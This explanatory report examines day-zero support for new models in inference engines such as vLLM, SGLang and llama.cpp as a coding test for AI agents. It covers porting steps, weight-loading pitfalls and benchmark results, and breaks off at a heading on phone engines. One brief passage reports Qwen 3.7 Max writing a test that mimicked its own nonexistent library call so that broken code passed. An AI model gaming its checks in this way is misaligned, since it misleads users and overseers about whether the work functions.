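# Day-Zero Framework Support as a Test of a Frontier Model's Coding Ability

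## What is day-zero support, and why propose it as a coding test?

Day-zero support means that an existing software library works with a new AI model on the day the model is released. These libraries are mostly inference engines, such as the open-source vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which load a trained model and run it to produce output. A new language model often has parts that none of these engines can run yet, and people who rely on an engine cannot use the model until someone writes the missing code. Language models can now do a good deal of programming themselves, so this work could serve as a coding test. The test would give a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) an engine and a newly released model, and check whether it can get the engine to run the new model.

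### What comes with a new model, and what an engine does with it

A developer who releases a model openly publishes a set of files called a checkpoint. Most of it consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A short configuration file gives the name of the architecture and sizes such as the number of layers. The checkpoint also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model works on, and a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

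The checkpoint usually lacks the code to run the model. Its configuration file only names the architecture, which is the sequence of computations that turns tokens into a prediction. Someone has to write those computations as code, and the first public version often goes into Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. The company's post *The PR you would have opened yourself* (2026) calls Transformers "the source of truth for model definitions". Transformers code is meant to be read, and people who work on other libraries wait for that version before they port the model.

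Inference engines are built largely for speed, and readable code is rarely fast. Willison (2025) explains that a language model handles a prompt in two phases. During prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a KV cache. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, reading the entire cache for each token. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. Engine developers therefore tune the two phases separately, write kernels (low-level routines that carry out one operation on one kind of chip) and manage the caches of many users at once. The range of models also keeps widening. SGLang, which reached version 1.0 on December 4, 2026, handles plain text models, image-capable language models and diffusion models, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026).

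All this tuning depends on assumptions about a model's internal structure. If a new model is an old design with new weights, the existing code will probably run it, and day-zero support takes almost no work. Support is harder when the model has new parts. *EngineAgent* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from small models for phones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 alternates ordinary attention with GatedDeltaNet layers, a form of linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of an entry for every earlier token, so an engine built only for growing KV caches has nowhere to store that summary. Google's Gemma 4 shares KV caches and adds separate embeddings for each layer.

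The same problem arises in a different place in large models. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, has convolution layers that need their own cache. According to vLLM's account of its day-zero support for Inkling, the straightforward way to split the model across several GPUs would have made every GPU repeat the same convolution and hold the same cache. The developers instead divided the convolution by channel, so that each GPU computes and stores only its own slice.

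Some models can run in vLLM without a port of their own. An older edition of vLLM's *Supported Models* gives the owner of an unsupported model two options: write the implementation, or open an issue and ask for one. The newer edition also describes a backend that runs a model's Transformers code inside vLLM, provided that code follows certain rules.

The other half of the proposal is the coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it stops. A language model by itself only produces text, so software called a scaffold or harness supplies the loop and the tools. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris et al., 2026) uses a scaffold that is about as bare as possible. Its benchmark consists of real past changes to SGLang. The model receives a written instruction, a copy of the code from before the change, and a command line. It can inspect, edit, build and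 test for up to 210 minutes or 350 steps, and then hidden tests check the result. The instruction for adding support for a new model can be very short. Hugging Face's example is "convert the olmo_hybrid architecture to MLX" (Apple's machine-learning framework), though it comes with a good deal of prepared guidance.

### How late support arrives

For large releases on the main server engines, support often arrives on release day. *How to check if your model is supported by vLLM* (Royer, 2026) credits the vLLM community with frequent day-zero support, so users just have to find out which version of vLLM they need. Keeping that up takes a lot of work. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM covers more than 1,000 architectures and 600 types of accelerator chip, and its developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026 alone, about 64 a day. By no means all of those changes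 add models.

The problem is worse outside the mainstream. Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* that general-purpose serving software struggles with "the long tail of new models, accelerators, and workloads". Phones show this because each has its own mix of ordinary processor (CPU), graphics processor (GPU) and neural processor (NPU), and the same new layer may need different code for each processor. Huang and colleagues looked up when four on-device engines first supported three small models from the spring of 2026. The engines were ExecuTorch (from the PyTorch project), Alibaba's MNN, llama.cpp and MLC-LLM.

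| Model and release date | ExecuTorch | MNN | llama.cpp | MLC-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, March 2 | 30 days (CPU, text only) | 0 days (CPU, GPU, NPU) | 0 days (CPU) | 6 days (GPU) |
| Gemma4-E2B-it, April 2 | no support | 7 days (CPU) | 0 days (CPU) | no support |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6, May 11 | no support | no support | 0 days (CPU) | no support |

Four of the twelve combinations had support on the first day, three got it between 6 and 30 days later, and five still had none when Huang and colleagues compiled the figures. llama.cpp supported all three models on the first day, but only on the CPU. Only one combination covers all three kinds of processor, probably because Alibaba makes both the model and the engine.

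These counts may understate the delay for users, because they stop at the first verified release or public pull request (a proposed change that the maintainers may not yet have accepted). So "0 days" doesn't necessarily mean that an ordinary user could install anything that day. On the other hand, the three models come from a paper about automating this work, so they are not a random sample, and an empty cell might only mean that few people wanted that model on that engine. Adding support can still take a lot of work. MNN's support for Qwen3.5-2B changed 42 files and more than 4,200 lines.

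### A model that ports itself, or a model that ports others

Using this work as a test could mean two things. A new model might write its own support, so that the patch ships with its release. Or any frontier model might write the support for whatever architecture has just appeared, no matter who built it.

A model can write its own support code for public engines because its developer must already have some other way to run it for training and testing. Willison (2025) linked to a related example in January 2025, a change that doubled the speed of llama.cpp in web browsers. The programmer Xuan-Son Nguyen reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights, had written 99% of the change, while Nguyen developed the tests and wrote the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 was improving the kind of engine that runs it, but it was not adding support for itself.

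This version of the test mostly concerns open-weight models, whose checkpoints anyone can download. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so a port to public vLLM would have nothing to load. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on changes to AI infrastructure. It classes GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and HY4 preview as open-source, and each of these could have shipped with a port it wrote itself. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which a public port would have been useless. OpenAI could set the same exercise on its internal software, but outsiders couldn't check the result.

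Self-support is also a different test for each model. A model with a conventional design has almost nothing to write, while one with several new layer types has a hard task, so the better programmer might well do worse.

Letting any model port any newly released model removes both problems. Several models, including closed ones, can then be given the same architecture and engine on the same day. Nearly all the published experiments are closer to this version. In *How I contributed a new model to the Transformers library using Codex*, Niels (2026), who had contributed about 50 models to the library over several years, describes using OpenAI's coding agent to add the video model VidEoMT. The software company Modular had agents rebuild Wan 2.1, a text-to-video model, in its own framework, and barred PyTorch, vLLM, Transformers and Diffusers from the final submission. This was the same kind of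 translation but not a day-zero port, since other libraries could already run Wan 2.1.

### The case for the test

The most obvious attraction of this test is that the work is real. Many coding benchmarks draw on programming contests or teaching exercises, and nobody needs another solution to those. A port has users waiting for it, and it can require changes in several languages and at several levels of a large codebase. The test therefore avoids the common complaint that the task is artificial, though that does not prove it measures coding ability well.

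However, a port that runs is still a burden to the project if no maintainer wants to look after it. *The PR you would have opened yourself* reports a tenfold rise in pull requests to Transformers since coding agents became good, with no matching rise in the number of reviewers.

Day-zero support also guards against memorization, because an architecture that first appears after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data. A model that ports it successfully has not simply recited a port it saw in training. This protection is weaker when the new architecture mostly recombines familiar parts, and if the agent can search the web, it ends when the first port is published.

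Unlike in most other programming, the right answer in this task is a set of numbers, which is easier to check than whether a web page looks good. The check requires a reference implementation, which is code that everyone accepts as the correct definition of the model, typically the one in Transformers. A grader can feed the same tokens to the reference and to the port, and each returns logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. If the reference returns *z* and the port returns *z′*, one natural measure of error is the relative difference ‖*z′* − *z*‖ / ‖*z*‖, the size of the discrepancy divided by the size of the correct output. It should be close to zero but is seldom exactly zero, because chips round their arithmetic and a different order of operations gives slightly different rounding. Huang and colleagues count a port as a success only if it compiles, runs on the actual phone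 and agrees with the reference in its logits.

Someone still has to decide how close is close enough. In its post, Hugging Face leaves the contributor and reviewer to judge from experience whether a 4% relative difference is acceptable.

Finally, new architectures keep supplying new tasks, whereas a fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models come to solve all of it or its answers leak into training data. Huang and colleagues report 24 days between versions 4.0 and 4.5 of MiniCPM-V, and about four months between Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n. But there are far more code changes than good test questions. Williams and colleagues screened 786 records of past work on SGLang and kept 53 tasks, of which 12 concern support for new models and hardware backends. Deng and colleagues started from 21,389 pull requests and kept 36. Much of that reduction was deliberate, since Deng and colleagues wanted only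 changes of at least 1,000 lines, but it still suggests that a release-day test would need considerable preparation in the little time available.

### Testing models on one's own work

Programmers have been doing something similar in private for years. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) presents nearly 100 tests drawn from Carlini's own past conversations with models. The tasks include turning a Python function into faster C, working out what some compressed JavaScript does, and writing a parser from a grammar. Most of the tests run the model's code and check the output.

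In April 2025 the programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, published *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*. He urged others to keep their own benchmarks and to add a task only when a leading model had failed it. Yang also sketched a heavier kind of test, the "codebase task", in which a programmer records the exact state of a project when asking a model for a new feature, then restores that state when the next model comes out and lets the new agent try. Doing this with an inference engine, starting from its state the day before it gained support for some architecture, would replay a day-zero task.

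By October 2025 Willison thought that building small applications from scratch had become too easy a test, and suggested instead spending a day working on real production code by prompting alone. This gives a programmer a feel for an agent but doesn't produce a score.

People still test models this way, and doing so reveals failures that a tidier test might miss. In August 2026, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* reported that Qwen 3.7 Max had built a chat feature that called a library in a way that does not work. The model's own test simulated the same nonexistent behaviour, so it passed. Its successor, Qwen 3.8 Max, used the real interface. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* applies the idea to the company's own Transformers library, measuring how well open models use it, including how much work they need to reach an answer.

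People want to conclude more from a day-zero test than from any of these. A personal benchmark only has to help its owner choose a model. Carlini was happy to accept a memorised answer as long as it was right, and said the collection was not a good benchmark of general capability.

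## What does adding a new model to an inference engine involve?

To add a model, a programmer has to write code that finds each of its weights and performs the right computations with them. The whole job is easiest to see in llama.cpp. Its core is C++ code that does not use PyTorch, the Python framework in which most researchers write their models, so a contributor has to specify nearly everything.

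### The steps in llama.cpp

llama.cpp's own guide for contributors starts with the file format. The engine doesn't load a checkpoint in the form in which its developer published it. A Python script first reads the configuration, the tokenizer and the tensors (the arrays of weights) and writes them all in a format called GGUF. The contributor extends this script with a small class for the new architecture, lists the tensors that the architecture contains, and maps each tensor's original name to a standard one. This is mostly tedious, because developers name the same thing in different ways. The normalization before attention is `input_layernorm` in GPT-NeoX, `ln_1` in GPT-2 and `norm_1` in MPT, and all of them become `attn_norm` in GGUF.

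Next, the contributor declares the architecture in the C++ code by giving it an identifier, repeating the list of tensors and adding code to read any unusual settings. Many models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside certain vectors. One variant pairs neighbouring numbers, while another pairs each number in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. The contributor has to pick the variant the model was trained with, because with the other one the program still compiles and runs but the position information is scrambled. The guide also warns that ggml, the library of tensor operations underneath llama.cpp, usually lists a tensor's dimensions in the reverse of PyTorch's order.

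The third step is the computation graph, which specifies the operations that turn tokens into logits and how the output of each one feeds the next. For a typical language model, the graph looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through layers that each normalize their input, apply attention and then apply a feed-forward network. Contributors can usually work from an existing graph, and the guide refers them to those for Llama, DBRX and BERT. If ggml already has every operation the model uses, the contributor has to connect them in the right order, but if any are missing, someone has to write them.

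Finally, the contributor tests the model on each backend, the part of the engine that serves one kind of processor. The main ones are CUDA for Nvidia GPUs, Metal for Apple devices, and the CPU. The tests listed in the guide cover text generation, the server, and the tool that compresses weights to fewer bits. Not every backend supports every operation, and a version of the guide hosted by Mintlify recommends supporting only the CPU in the first pull request and adding the others later. That recommendation probably explains why llama.cpp supported all three phone models in the earlier table on release day, but only on the CPU.

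### How vLLM, SGLang and Transformers differ

vLLM and SGLang are built on PyTorch and read the published checkpoint directly, so there is no conversion step. According to vLLM's *Basic Model*, a contributor begins by copying the model's existing PyTorch code, removes whatever only training needs, and turns the rest into a model class that fits the engine. One change concerns the shape of the input. PyTorch code for research usually takes a rectangular batch of sequences, padded to equal length. vLLM instead puts the tokens of many users' requests end to end in one long list, along with each token's position.

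The contributor replaces the model's attention with the engine's own attention layer, which manages the KV cache, so they normally don't have to write any cache code. They give each layer a unique name so that the engine can distinguish their caches. If the model alternates between full attention and sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, the class also has to pass the right window size to each layer.

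The contributor has more work to do when a layer stores information about earlier tokens in another way. Mamba layers, for example, like linear attention, have a fixed-size state that the engine overwrites at every token. The contributor has to declare the state's shape and data type so that the engine can set aside memory for it.

A large model also has to be split across several GPUs, and the contributor chooses how to split each weight matrix. Suppose a feed-forward network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. The first can use vLLM's `ColumnParallelLinear`, which gives each GPU the whole input and has it compute part of the output. The second can use `RowParallelLinear`, which takes those parts as its input, multiplies each by the matching part of the matrix, and adds up the results from all the GPUs. With this pairing, the GPUs exchange data only once, at the end.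 The contributor can also copy small matrices to every GPU, which is easier but saves no memory.

SGLang works in much the same way. SGLang's *How to Support New Models* says a contributor needs to add only one file to support a text model. A model that also takes images needs several more pieces, including a processor for the image data, code that reserves places for images among the text tokens, and a function that turns image features into vectors the language model can use.

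Adding a model to Transformers is different because readers are supposed to be able to learn how the model works from the code, as well as run it. Cuenca's slide deck *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers* (2026) describes a modular system in which contributors write only what differs from existing models. If a new model is Llama with a different normalization, its file can inherit the rest from Llama. Contributors also have much less work to do on caches and GPUs than in vLLM. But Transformers is often the first framework to add a model, so the contributor may have no clean version to copy from.

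### Loading the weights, and how it goes wrong

Weight loading is a good example of how a port can fail without any error message. In attention, the engine multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, then averages the tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better. It does this in many parallel units called heads.

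Take a model with 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, which are the sizes in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each key-value head serves four query heads. The query matrix therefore has 32 × 128 = 4,096 rows, while the key and value matrices have 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows each. The checkpoint stores them separately as `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj`. vLLM stacks them into one matrix of 6,144 rows, because a GPU performs one large multiplication more efficiently than three smaller ones:

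| Rows of the stacked matrix | Contents | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | query | 4,096 |
| 4,097 to 5,120 | key | 1,024 |
| 5,121 to 6,144 | value | 1,024 |

Stacking doesn't change the mathematics. If *x* is the token's vector, multiplying it by the stacked matrix gives *W*<sub>Q</sub>*x*, *W*<sub>K</sub>*x* and *W*<sub>V</sub>*x* one after the other, and the engine cuts the result at rows 4,096 and 5,120. In an exercise from the online course vLLM Engineer, students confirm that the slices match three separate multiplications to within 10<sup>−12</sup>.

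The loading code needs a small table that assigns each of the three matrices to its place in the stack. In the example from Mintlify's pages on vLLM, the table assigns `q_proj` to the part of `qkv_proj` labelled "q". If the contributor swaps the other two entries, the key matrix ends up in rows 5,121 to 6,144 and the value matrix in rows 4,097 to 5,120. Both have 1,024 rows, so they still fit, and the server starts and answers requests.

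The answers are nonsense, though. For a query *q*, the correct output of a head is

Σ<sub>j</sub> softmax<sub>j</sub>(*q* · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √128) *v*<sub>j</sub>

where *j* runs over the tokens so far and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. After the swap, the engine computes

Σ<sub>j</sub> softmax<sub>j</sub>(*q* · *v*<sub>j</sub> / √128) *k*<sub>j</sub>

For example, suppose the vectors have two components, so the divisor is √2, and the query is (2, 0). Token A has key (2, 0) and value (0, 1), and token B has key (0, 2) and value (1, 0). With keys and values loaded correctly, A gets 94% of the weight and the output is about (0.06, 0.94). With them swapped, B gets 80% of the weight and the output is about (0.39, 1.61). The engine has given most of the weight to the wrong token and averaged the keys instead of the values. In Llama 3 8B this would happen in all 32 layers.

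A loader that checks shapes will stop with an error if it tries to put the 4,096 query rows into the space for 1,024 key rows. But a shape check misses other mistakes. The query matrix in this example is 4,096 by 4,096, so it would pass the check even if it were transposed. A checkpoint that arrives already stacked may also have its rows in a different order. For instance, it could store four query heads, then their key head, then their value head, and repeat this eight times. Each group would have 768 rows, so the total would still be 6,144 and the check would pass.

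Splitting the model over two GPUs creates another opportunity for error. Each GPU should get 16 query heads, 4 key heads and 4 value heads, or 2,048 + 512 + 512 rows. Cutting the stacked matrix in half would be wrong because the first 3,072 rows are all query rows. vLLM's `QKVParallelLinear` layer handles the split correctly and copies key-value heads when there are more GPUs than heads, but the contributor still has to specify which matrix is which.

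AWS Neuron's *Canonical Model*, a porting guide for Amazon's AI chips, recommends opening the checkpoint and looking at the actual tensor names and shapes before writing any loading code. This is more work than it might seem, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 291 named tensors, according to vLLM Engineer, although most repeat the same pattern in each layer.

### Nine layers, from chat template to kernel

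A port can be incomplete in places other than weight loading. Huang and colleagues divide a phone engine's code into nine software layers, which are distinct from the layers of the neural network.

| | Layer of the engine | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat template and tokenization | marking speakers' turns and splitting text into tokens |
| 2 | Multimodal preprocessing | preparing images and other non-text input |
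| 3 | Model configuration | settings such as the number of layers and heads |
| 4 | Input and output tensor contracts | the shape and data type of the arrays that parts of the model exchange |
| 5 | Module mapping | the engine's equivalent for each PyTorch module |
| 6 | Weight sharing and KV sharing | weights or caches that several parts of the model use in common |
| 7 | Attention and KV cache | how the model uses earlier tokens, and how the engine stores them |
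| 8 | Operator wrapping | the operations that the graph calls, with versions for each backend |
| 9 | Operator kernel | the low-level code for a particular chip |

A phone engine goes through this list twice. On a desktop computer, an exporter converts the model into a file for the phone, which involves the first eight layers. A runtime on the phone then reads that file and runs the model, which involves all nine. If a contributor adds a feature to only one of the two programs, the model won't work.

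Supporting Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B in MNN required changes throughout this list. The model's chat format and image patch size belong to the input layers, and the shape and type of an index tensor for images belong to the middle of the list. Its linear attention required a new operation called `FusedLinearAttention`, a CPU version of that operation, and code for the vector instructions of ARM processors. MNN's patch of 42 files and over 4,200 lines covers the exporter, the runtime, and both the CPU and GPU backends. ExecuTorch's patch for the same model changed only 20 files and over 1,000 lines, but it covered only text on the CPU, so "support for Qwen3.5-2B" can mean jobs of very different sizes.

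Debugging on a phone is slow too. The programmer compiles the code on a desktop computer, copies the program and the converted model to the phone, runs them, and copies the logs back. An error that appears on the phone may have started in the exporter, several steps earlier. Coding agents have often missed one of the nine layers or given up before reaching the phone.

### Three levels of difficulty

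A new model is easiest to add when the engine already supports its architecture, because its architecture name can be made an alias for an existing class. Meta's Code World Model (CWM) was trained in an unusual way, to predict what Python programs do as they run, but its network is conventional. vLLM pull request 25611 therefore mapped CWM's architecture name to the existing Llama class instead of adding a new one. vLLM's list of supported models gives `CwmForCausalLM` its own row, like any other architecture, so readers can't tell from the list how little work an entry took.

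A new combination of known parts is somewhat harder to add. Nvidia's Nemotron-H mixes ordinary attention with Mamba-2 layers. vLLM has code for both, so the contributor has to arrange them in the right order, declare the size of the Mamba state, and mark the model as a hybrid so that the engine provides both kinds of memory. The change can be smaller. In *convert.py fails importing a new model architecture*, a GitHub discussion among llama.cpp users, one commenter explains that contributors added support for StableLM2 1.6B by declaring the model's extra tensors as optional, and the existing graph used them whenever they were present.

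The hardest case is an operation that the engine doesn't have, such as the linear attention in Qwen3.5. Ordinary attention has a cost problem that linear attention is meant to solve. As PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) explains, the memory for the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the time for prefill grows with its square. In Qwen3.5's GatedDeltaNet layers, the fixed-size summary that takes the place of the cache is one matrix *S* per head. At each token *t*, the engine updates the matrix and reads from it:

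*S*<sub>t</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> *S*<sub>t−1</sub> (*I* − β<sub>t</sub> *k*<sub>t</sub> *k*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>) + β<sub>t</sub> *v*<sub>t</sub> *k*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>

output<sub>t</sub> = *S*<sub>t</sub> *q*<sub>t</sub>

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. A smaller α makes old information fade faster, while β controls how far the new value replaces the one *S* held for that key. An engine could compute this with ordinary matrix operations, one token at a time, but a 10,000-token prompt would then need 10,000 rounds of small operations in every such layer. To run at a useful speed, the layer needs its own kernel that processes many tokens together and still gives the same result.

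On a CPU, that kernel may be C++ or assembly code, while on a phone's GPU it may have to be a program for the Vulkan graphics system. For a neural processor, the contributor may have to rewrite the graph and use the chip maker's compiler. Huang and colleagues identify the linear attention kernel as the main obstacle to running Qwen3.5-2B on llama.cpp's Vulkan backend.

However, how hard a model is to add depends on the engine and the date. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Next already alternated GatedDeltaNet with full attention. To run it in September 2025, vLLM (2025) used kernels from the open-source project Flash Linear Attention and a cache manager that handles both kinds of layer. When Qwen3.5 came out in March 2026, vLLM already supported its linear attention, which was still a new operation for some phone backends. Anyone who uses ports as test questions would therefore have to rate the difficulty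 of each pairing of a model with a specific engine version.

Even the big server engines keep needing new operations. Inkling, the Thinking Machines model, had two. Its relative attention adds a learned term to each attention score based on the distance between tokens, which requires a dedicated kernel. According to vLLM's release post, Thinking Machines and Colfax Research supplied a kernel for Nvidia GPUs, and AMD GPUs had no support on the first day. The second new operation was the convolution mentioned earlier, which covers the latest four tokens. vLLM's developers stored the previous three tokens as if they were the KV cache of a sliding-window attention layer, so the existing cache manager could handle them. The model's successor, Inkling 2 Small, brought another new decode kernel in November 2026, according to vLLM's announcement.

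A model that runs may still lack features that users expect. The notes for vLLM version 0.26.0 list six pull requests for Inkling. One contains the basic model, and the others add features such as faster execution and support for an older generation of Nvidia GPUs and for small add-on weights used in fine-tuned versions. A test that stops at the first correct answer therefore covers only part of Inkling's "day-zero support".

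The vLLM-Kunlun project, which adapts vLLM to Baidu's Kunlun chips, rates the effort of a port in stars based on the type of model. A model that vLLM already supports gets one star, a mixture-of-experts version of a known model gets two, and a new architecture gets three. Models that take images get four, whether or not any of their operations are new. This makes some sense, because such a model has a vision network, a language model, and a part that connects them, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

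### Running Transformers code inside vLLM

Some new models need no new engine code. If vLLM has no class of its own for a model, it automatically uses the model's Transformers code. In the post that introduced this feature, vLLM (2025) uses a single command to serve Helium, a small model from the French lab Kyutai that vLLM didn't yet support natively.

This works because attention, the slowest and most engine-specific part, can be swapped out. Transformers models that follow the rules look up their attention function by name in a table, and vLLM puts its own function in that table before it runs the model. The rest of the network runs unchanged, while vLLM manages the caches and the request queue. The model's code has to declare that it permits the replacement and pass certain arguments down to the attention layer. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many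 subnetworks, must also arrange those subnetworks in a standard way.

The Transformers route used to be slower, since a hand-written class could also merge operations and divide the work better among GPUs. That gap has largely closed for common designs. *Native-speed vLLM transformers modeling backend* (Mellor and Lysandre, 2026) compares the two routes on three Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs. The Transformers route was at least as fast on each of them. It now finds familiar patterns in the model's code and rewrites them. One of these rewrites replaces separate query, key and value matrices with the stacked version described above, which a contributor once had to do by hand. Three models from the same family are a narrow sample, but vLLM's developers trusted the approach enough to move the OLMo and OLMo 2 models to it in version 0.26.0.

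The fallback doesn't help with many of the hardest ports. In July 2026 it did not yet support linear attention, though Mellor and Lysandre expected that to change soon. According to vLLM's documentation, it supports only full and sliding-window attention. The fallback also still requires someone to write the Transformers version of the model. In a coding test, an easy model may already work in vLLM before the agent writes any code, so the person who sets the test has to check for that first.

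### Translating a reference implementation

Transformers has code for over 450 architectures, according to Mellor and Lysandre. When such code exists, porting a model to an inference engine mostly means translating it. LMSYS (2025), the organization behind SGLang, describes the key step as replacing standard Hugging Face components with SGLang's faster ones.

A port from vLLM to SGLang can be even more mechanical, because the two engines have similar interfaces. Following SGLang's guide, the contributor replaces vLLM's `Attention` with `RadixAttention`, swaps the normalization and activation layers for SGLang's versions, removes the code that picks the next token, and adds a line at the end that registers the class. These changes require little understanding of why the model was designed as it was. Moving from Transformers to llama.cpp is a bigger step, because the contributor has to work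 in a different programming language and write out the computation graph.

The reference code also provides details that a contributor would otherwise have to guess, such as whether the model normalizes its queries before or after the rotation for position, and whether it limits large values inside the feed-forward network and at what number. A programmer, or a language model that has seen many similar architectures, can easily fill such a gap with the usual choice. The AWS Neuron guide warns against this because a "reasonable default" can hide the fact that something is missing. It tells contributors to confirm a feature from the configuration or the Hugging Face code, or else to leave it out and flag it for review. When the port gives wrong answers, the contributor can run it and the reference code on the same prompt and find the first layer at which they diverge.

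The work is harder when the contributor has only a paper and the developer's research code. The first person to add a model to Transformers is often in this position. The research code may mix the model with the training system, depend on specific library versions, or contain kernels written for one type of GPU. The contributor has to work out which parts define the model and which are there for convenience. If the code runs, though, the contributor can compare the port's outputs with the original's.

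With a paper and a checkpoint but no code, the contributor has to reconstruct the model, partly from clues in the checkpoint. For example, a query matrix with 4,096 rows and a key matrix with 1,024 show that there are four query heads for every key-value head, but not whether there are 32 query heads of size 128 or 64 of size 64. The configuration file will usually answer that, but neither file gives the order of operations, and papers often leave out such details. The contributor has no correct logits to compare with, and can only check whether the text looks sensible and whether the model reaches its developer's published scores. This work is much closer to research than to translation, and a good result would show more about a coding agent than a port from clean Transformers code would.

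## How often do coding agents succeed at it?

Coding agents running models from summer 2026 added a new model in roughly a third of their attempts, an estimate based on two controlled studies. Williams and colleagues had eleven language models try to add three new models to SGLang, and 35 of the 99 attempts passed. Huang and colleagues tested four agents on phone engines, and the best completed 4 of 12 ports. Both studies used very few tasks, so how they chose and graded those tasks matters a good deal.

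### The SGLang tasks

Williams and colleagues took their 53 tasks from changes that SGLang had merged since December 2025. Sixteen tasks combine two to six related pull requests, because developers often build one feature in several steps. The agent starts from the base commit, the code just before the change, and gets an instruction with a median length of 200 words. It can't reach the public web except for Hugging Face, where it downloads checkpoints. The human developers' change is the reference solution, which proves that the task is possible. This solution changes 553 lines in the median task and 6,077 in the largest.

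Any code that passes the hidden tests counts as a success, even if it differs from the human version. Fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour, so they fail on the untouched repository and must pass afterwards. Pass-to-pass tests check that the agent hasn't broken existing features. In the task on Google's Gemma 4, for example, the tests load the official checkpoint and confirm that each token goes through eight of the model's 128 experts. They also send text and images through the server's public interfaces. The attempt must pass every test, so a port that handles text perfectly but gets images wrong fails.

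Every model attempted every task three times. The main score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over the three runs. The twelve tasks on new models and hardware backends form a family called "model and backend enablement".

| Model | All 53 tasks | Model and backend enablement (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 50% |
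| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 22% |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 46% | 31% |
| Inkling S | 35% | 14% |

The eleven models together passed 42.9% of their attempts at enablement tasks, the lowest rate of the benchmark's six families. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie over the whole benchmark, but Opus leads Sol by 22 points on enablement. Claude Sonnet 5, which is well behind both overall, ties with Opus for first place in this family. These differences are less reliable than they look, because each model made only 36 attempts in the family. The 22-point gap amounts to eight attempts, and three attempts at the same task are hardly independent.

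The table shows each model at its best setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Over all 53 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41% at low effort and 75% at maximum effort, where an average task costs about $12. Results also vary by chance. At maximum effort, Sol solved 83% of the tasks at least once in three tries, but only 68% all three times.

### Only three of the tasks add a new model

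"Model and backend enablement" is a broader category than day-zero support. Only three of its twelve tasks ask for basic support for a new model. One is Gemma 4, in a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion parameters. Another is Qwen3.5, and the third is SDAR, a family of models that generate text in blocks instead of strictly one token at a time. Williams and colleagues give the number of successful attempts for these three and for six other tasks in the family:

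| What the agent had to add to SGLang | New model? | Passes out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | yes | 9 |
| SDAR | yes | 10 |
| Gemma 4 | yes | 16 |
| Prefix caching and GPU graphs for diffusion language models | no | 0 |
| A backend that runs Transformers code | no | 4 |
| Scores from classification models | no | 14 |
| Mixture-of-experts models under Transformers 5 | no | 21 |
| Speculative decoding for Gemma 4 | no | 26 |
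| Piecewise GPU graphs for Gemma 4 | no | 29 |

Agents passed 35 of 99 attempts (35%) to add support for the three new models. For Gemma 4, they passed 16 of 33 attempts (48%) at the initial port and 55 of 66 (83%) at two other tasks. One of these adds speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. The other records sequences of GPU operations so that the engine can replay them with less overhead. Both tasks presumably start from a repository that can already run Gemma 4, so the agent has a working port to build on.

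Qwen3.5 has the fewest passes of the three. Some of the difference may come from a stricter check rather than the difficulty of linear attention. Its port had to pass 21 tests, against five each for SDAR and Gemma 4, and a single failed test fails the whole attempt. Across the three tasks, 49 of the 64 failures appeared only in the tests that start a real server with the real model.

The 35% figure covers all eleven models, and the weakest ones lower it. The best models probably did considerably better, given that Opus 5 passed 72% of its attempts in the family as a whole. But no model passed the diffusion task, though the human solution passes it.

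The choice of tasks also affects the percentage. Williams and colleagues dropped 28 candidate tasks because agents solved them too often and 13 because no agent had solved them, and they replaced 17 that were too broad with narrower ones. So very hard ports, and easy ones such as a new name for an existing Llama class, would have had little chance of being included. All the tasks also had to run on a CPU or a single Nvidia H100 GPU, so none of them tests whether an agent can split a large model across several GPUs correctly. The 35% is therefore a success rate on ports of middling difficulty that need at most one GPU, not an estimate of how many of next year's new models an agent could add to SGLang.

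### Twelve ports to phone engines

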